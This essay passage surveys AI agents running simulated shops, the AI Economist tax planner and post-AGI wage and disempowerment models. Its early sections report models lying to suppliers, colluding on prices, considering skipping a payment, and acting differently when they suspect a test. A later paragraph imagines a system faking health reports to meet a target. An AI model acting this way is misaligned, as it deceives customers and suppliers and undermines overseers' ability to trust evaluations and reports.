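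The percentages are relative, so the seriousness of each increase depends on the starting rate. A rise of 188.6 percent would take disinformation from 2 posts in 100 to about 6, or from 20 to about 58. Populist rhetoric is also not dishonest in itself, and some voters may want more of it. A larger weakness is that the audience included no people. A model playing a customer may be easier to fool than a person who has to pay for the product. Unlike the model, real customers can return a bad purchase or leave an angry review, which gives sellers some reason to stay honest.

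### Choosing the objective for a tax system

An older project started from a broader goal than profit. Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, created small simulated economies in which workers gather materials, trade them and build houses. The workers learn by trial and error how to do well under the current taxes, including how to game them. A planner, which also learns by trial and error, sets the tax rates and receives the score

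equality × productivity.

Productivity is total income. Equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. Suppose one tax system leads to a total income of 100 with equality of 0.60, and another leads to 85 with equality of 0.75. Multiplying total income by equality gives the first a score of 60 and the second 63.75, so the planner chooses the second, whereas a planner that maximised only total income would choose the first.

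In the simulations, the planner beat existing tax formulas by 16 percent on this trade-off. The strongest of those formulas was by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The planner set a higher top tax rate and paid larger net subsidies to people with low incomes.

The AI chose high top tax rates to maximise a score that Zheng and colleagues had designed, so its choice doesn't show that such rates are best. By multiplying equality by income, they decided that raising equality by a tenth is worth about a 9 percent loss of income, however poor or rich the economy is. They also left effort out, so the score would be the same if the workers had to work twice as long for the same income. Someone who cared more about leisure, or only about the poorest worker, would have written a different formula and might have got different taxes.

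Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, tried a second objective, a sum of workers' utilities. In one setting, the planner beat Saez's method on that objective by over 8 percent with four workers but only 2 percent with ten. On equality times productivity, it led by over 12 percent with four workers and 8.6 percent with ten.

The results also weakened when people replaced the simulated workers. In the 2020 study's online experiments, the AI's tax policy and Saez's produced similar trade-offs between equality and productivity, though the AI's did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up on pandemic policy, presents its work as a proof of concept and does not endorse using its policies in the real world.

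### Why the results differ

Given the same instruction, Opus 4.7 lied and Opus 4.8 mostly did not, so a model's behaviour must depend on its earlier training as well as its goal. Andon Labs thinks models learn to misbehave when their training environment rewards them for it, which fits El and Zou's results. But companies publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders cannot check whether this explains the difference between the two versions of Claude.

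The wording of the goal also matters, at least for pricing. It is unknown whether wording explains the contrast between Claudius and the later vending agents, because the model and the customers changed too. An easy experiment would be to have one model run the same shop three times, with instructions to make a profit, then to make the highest possible profit, and finally to make the highest profit without lying to anyone. El and Zou's results suggest that the model may stop following the last instruction if developers later train it on its earnings.

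Competition has mixed effects. Agents cannot fix prices without rivals, but they lied to suppliers even when they ran the only machine. Competition also lowered prices when agents did not collude. El and Zou describe a pressure that comes from winning an audience by any means that works, and a monopolist that trained its model only on sales could create the same pressure.

The hardest difference to interpret is whether a model believes the situation is real. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation. It once decided that this made coordinating prices acceptable, but another time it declined to do so because collusion was "probably against the rules". Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because its customers were simulated. By contrast, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to collude, reasoning that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

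Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, and five days later Andon Labs published its findings about broken agreements. A model that treats the test as a game may behave better with real customers, just as honest people bluff at poker. According to TechFeed, Petersson replied that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. Conversely, a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. The problems reported in real shops were mostly bad business decisions, which is mildly reassuring, but those shops have been few and small.

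None of these experiments can show what would happen if AI ran much of an economy. A vending agent cannot change wages or lobby for a new law, and the money its customers have does not depend on whether AI has taken their jobs. The AI Economist lets workers respond to policy, but the results above come from economies of four or ten workers. A cartel of vending machines also harms very few people, and they can go to another shop. If thousands of shops in a city used the same model to set prices, customers might have nowhere cheaper to go, even if the shops had never communicated with each other.

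## Whether an automated economy would still serve people

Growth has tended to serve ordinary people because companies needed them as workers. People get most of the money they spend from wages, and those wages let them decide, as buyers, what companies should produce.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP and workers' share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. In the paper's example, farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mostly out of self-interest, and customers can pay for it because most of them do useful work too.

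Being needed gives people bargaining power, but they must also be free to use it. Slave economies depended on labour as much as any other, yet they did not serve the slaves, who could neither refuse to work nor earn money to spend. Some people also do well for other reasons, such as having a vote, and many pensioners today live well without working.

### From lost wages to lost influence

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could eventually do that other work too. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computers that run it, without paying minimum wage or payroll tax. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose business to faster rivals. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would make companies rely on AI even more.

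The money that used to pay workers would then go to whoever owns the computers, the AI models and the land. Companies produce for those who can pay, so they would do less to meet former workers' wants. Strikes and boycotts would lose their force, because employers would not need the strikers and the boycotters would have little to spend. Output could grow quickly while all this happened.

Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people remain well off but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 and people consume 70 of it. If output grows by 20 percent a year and people's consumption by 2 percent, then after 20 years the economy produces 3,834 and people consume 104. They consume almost 50 percent more than before, but less than 3 percent of output. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford even food and housing because automated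 businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

### Who directs the rest of the output

Whether the first outcome is bad depends on what the other 97 percent of output is used for. Human owners might still direct it, and could spend it on hospitals or yachts or reinvest it to consume more later. If there were only a few owners, the economy would be extremely unequal, but it would still serve them.

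Alternatively, production might mainly feed further production. Automated mines would supply factories that make robots, and the robots would build more mines, factories and power stations. Kulveit and colleagues think almost all economic activity could end up like this, serving goals that have nothing to do with people.

The two economies might look the same for years, as the planners who wanted wheat and tools did. Both would invest heavily, consume little and have high GDP growth, since GDP counts investment. They would differ in whether human owners could turn the output to their own use when they wanted to. Shareholders who can order a company to pay a dividend have this power. Even without a rebellion by AI systems, they might lose it if they came to depend on automated managers whose decisions they could not follow. Companies that paid generous dividends might also grow more slowly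 than those that reinvested everything, and end up with a small share of the economy.

### Wages in Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models what happens to wages once AI can do all economically valuable work. In the model, the number of workers stays the same while compute, the number of calculations that all computers can perform each second, keeps growing. Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if output can keep growing only if the supply of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck. Work such as hospitality may be "supplementary", meaning that the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it.

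A fixed number of people cannot supply ever more bottleneck work, so companies eventually automate all of it. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H).

Q is compute, H is the compute needed to replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Human work still has value because it frees compute for other uses, so competition sets each worker's wage at the value of the compute needed to replace them. The table shows what happens if H is 100 and A is 1.

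| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50 percent |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 percent |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 percent |

Wages stay the same while labour's share of income falls towards zero. Supplementary work does not change this, because employers would replace a musician with AI if the musician's wage rose above the cost of the AI.

This may take many years. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ in 2023, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match 8 billion people, compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold, which would take over 16 years even if it doubled every year. But AI systems may need far less compute than a brain for many jobs, so these figures are only a rough guide.

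Wages can also keep rising if AI does scientific research. In Restrepo's extended model, better technology makes both compute and workers more productive. In one plausible-looking case, compute grows by 20 percent a year, technology by 10 percent and output by 30 percent. His equations then imply that wages rise by 10 percent a year, much faster than today, but labour's share still falls towards zero.

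Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a group of workers could earn more by moving to a zone without AI and producing everything the old way, their move would raise output. But competitive markets already produce as much as they can, so the workers must be earning at least as much where they are. Individual workers may still earn less. If compute is plentiful and AI suddenly learns the last task that only translators could do, translators' wages drop at once, even if other people's rise.

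### When people must compete for land

Restrepo's proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land, people in the zone without AI have to compete with automated companies for it.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider an economy in which landowners receive 5 percent of income. Suppose machines can replace workers perfectly and multiply until the combined supply of human and machine work is a thousand times larger. Without other technical progress, their formula implies that output and land rents rise about 700-fold while wages fall by about 29 percent. A family that once spent 5 percent of its wages on land would need 50 times its new wages to rent the same amount.

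Better technology could offset the fall in wages, and Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents combined would still rise. That would protect landowners but not their tenants.

Economists often argue that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because she can spend the time operating instead. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, objects that an AI system doesn't have to choose between the two tasks if its owner can start another copy. Human work might then sell for a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, or for nothing if supervising it costs more than the work is worth.

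Kulveit's scenario seems to contradict Restrepo's result, but the two make different assumptions. People who had land, energy and the right to trade with one another could always go back to the old economy, so their wages could not collapse. The scenario becomes plausible if they lack any of these.

Trammell and Korinek mention that people may go on paying for human childcare, sport and religious services. They compare human workers to horses and sailing boats. Motors replaced both in most uses, but total spending on them never came close to zero. This is only mildly reassuring, because people can value horses enough to spend money on them without giving them much say in how they live.

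### Whether output can grow without human buyers

A common objection is that companies could not keep growing if people were too poor to buy their products. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek describe, machines build more machines, and their number grows at the rate

s × A − d,

where s is the share of output that goes into new machines, A is how many machines a machine can build in a year, and d is the share that wear out. If A is 0.5 and d is 0.1, an economy that uses 60 percent of its output for new machines grows by 20 percent a year. If people stop consuming the other 40 percent and it goes into machines too, growth doubles to 40 percent. Korinek himself holds that an economy could run entirely without human workers or buyers, although he does not think people would want one that did.

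The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends the same conclusion in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* and the discussion below it. He first imagines AI systems that want cars and films, as people do. Their economy could grow just as a human economy grows with its population. He then supposes that they want to cure cancer or build paperclip factories instead. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, puts about $2 billion a year into rockets, and Byrnes thinks the economy would not collapse if everyone spent their spare money on such projects. An economy needs buyers, but they don't have to want what people usually want.

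One commenter replies that it matters whether the buyer expects a financial return. Bezos can spend his own money on rockets for its own sake. But if every large company announced it would spend all its money on rockets, investors would expect losses and share prices would crash. AI systems could therefore spend this way only if their preferences had become disconnected from those of their human owners.

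Byrnes calls the distinction mere accounting. National accounts would treat food for slaves as an input, like petrol for a tractor, but would count the same food as consumption if the slaves became indentured servants. GDP would rise even though nothing on the farm had changed.

Byrnes is right that a machine economy is physically possible, since a factory can use ore and electricity no matter who owns it. But as the commenter points out, human investors will not pay forever for factories that never produce anything they want. Growth without human consumption would therefore require either AI systems that control money themselves or owners who want growth for its own sake.

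Another commenter expects growing inequality to destroy demand long before that. Someone else replies that in recent decades poor Americans have stayed as poor or become slightly richer while the rich have become much richer, so inequality has not destroyed demand. This is weaker evidence about an automated economy, because most Americans still had wages then. A sudden loss of wages could cause a deep recession before spending by owners and automated companies replaced spending by workers.

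Kulveit suggests that if AI systems own capital and have goals of their own, their spending should probably count as consumption. Statisticians who followed this rule could keep reporting that consumption was 70 percent of GDP even if none of the consumers were human.

### Whether a growth economy produces growth-seeking AI

O'Neill, Vrizzi and their co-authors, who criticise accelerationism, trace the danger to the goal of growth itself. They argue that developing AGI in an economy that aims at endless growth would amount to training it to pursue growth too. A superintelligent system might then treat people as resources for its own expansion.

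They want economies to aim for sufficiency instead, guided by the "Doughnut", a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the minimum people need of things like health, education and energy, and its outer ring marks how much pressure the environment can take. A society should stay between the two rings on every measure, so higher incomes cannot make up for a shortage of clean water. This goes further than satisficing on one number, because no single goal may crowd out the others.

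An economy's goal is weak evidence of what goals its AI systems will have. A system gets its goals from its training and instructions, which need not match the aims of the society around it. Claudius operated in one of the world's richest market economies, with instructions to make a profit, and sold metal cubes at a loss. A cooperative in an economy without growth could also build a dangerous system by giving it a badly chosen target. If the cooperative told a powerful system to raise everyone's reported health above the Doughnut's minimum, the system might change the reports because that is easier than improving people's health.

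A more modest and convincing claim is that competition for profit affects what companies build, how quickly they release it, and what they reward in training. When El and Zou trained models to win sales, the models became more deceptive. But this pressure would remain if growth stopped, because it comes from competition. Companies in an economy of constant size would still compete for customers, perhaps harder, because each could expand only by taking business from others.

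Several of the reforms O'Neill and colleagues propose deal directly with competition. They would turn the leading AI companies into collectively owned non-profits, or move the research to an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. They would also favour specialised tools over systems that act on their own. A country could adopt all of these reforms and still want its economy to grow.

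### What resource caps would achieve

O'Neill and colleagues also want to limit data centres' energy use. Greater efficiency alone may not reduce it, because companies often respond to lower costs by producing more. If each computing task takes half as much energy and companies run three times as many tasks, total energy use rises by half. A cap at the original level would limit them to twice as many tasks.

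In Restrepo's model, a cap on compute would also protect labour's share. If compute in the table could never exceed 900, workers would keep 10 percent of income permanently. But the cap wouldn't make them richer, because their total wages would be 100 with or without it. In an economy with scarce land, the cap would help more, because fewer machines would compete with people for land.

A cap on energy could slow the change and give governments time to respond, although compute would still rise above 900 as computers became more efficient. The harm from a cap would depend on what people gave up, which might include new medicines as well as more entertainment. A country that adopted a cap alone might also fall behind its military rivals, so the policy would work best if countries agreed to it together and could check each other's compliance.

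### Sharing the income

Supporters of growth can accept much of this diagnosis and still prefer to share the output. When compute in the table reaches 9,900, it earns 9,900 a year. A 10 percent tax on that income would raise 990, almost ten times the total wages people would earn under a cap. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns.

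O'Neill and colleagues support a wealth tax and propose a basic income. However, they worry that a payment without work would leave people without a purpose, and would rather use the gains from AI to guarantee jobs in areas such as education and mental health support. Restrepo has a related worry. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI economy nobody would miss them. Guaranteed jobs would give people something to do, but those people still wouldn't be missed unless the work depended on a person doing it.

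Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution makes people dependent on the state just as the state becomes less dependent on them. They compare this to countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments need little tax from their citizens and can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with automated police and soldiers, would have even less reason to listen to its citizens.

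Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so resource wealth does not always have this effect. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its government still needs citizens to work and pay taxes. Its example is therefore better evidence that good institutions can survive a windfall than that they can survive when nobody needs the population's work or taxes.

### Sharing ownership and control

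Broad ownership might make people less dependent on the government. Suppose everyone in two countries receives 1,000 dollars a month, in one as a state benefit and in the other as dividends from shares in AI companies. A parliament can cut the benefit in its next budget, but it would have to seize property to take the shares. Shareholders can also vote on what companies do. Ruan (2026) similarly argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that ownership is part of how an economy distributes its gains from the start, so governments should not treat distribution as a later correction.

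People in debt might sell their shares, and after a generation a few families could own most of them. A ban on sales would prevent this, but the shares could still lose value if new companies displaced the old ones. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which had most of the wealth when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shares in the whole economy would protect people better than shares in today's leading companies.

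Kulveit points out that a property right is often just an entry in a database, and that it protects the owner only while the state is willing and able to defend it. Shares and benefits both ultimately depend on political control, though courts may make shares harder to take away than benefits.

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that labour-replacing AI reduces society's incentives to care about people and entrenches whoever already has power. If so, governments would have to set limits early. Kulveit and colleagues discuss requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting the assets that AI systems may own, and taxing income from AI more heavily as it grows. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. Each rule would reduce output somewhat, so companies have a reason to evade it, and countries that reject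 it may become richer and stronger than those that adopt it.

People will have more power to win these protections while companies and armies still need their work. Governments could act before they know how disruptive AI will be, for example by passing a tax that takes effect only if labour's share of income falls below 50 percent. The tax would cost little if that never happened, but if it did, the companies that owed it would have the money and the motive to get it repealed.
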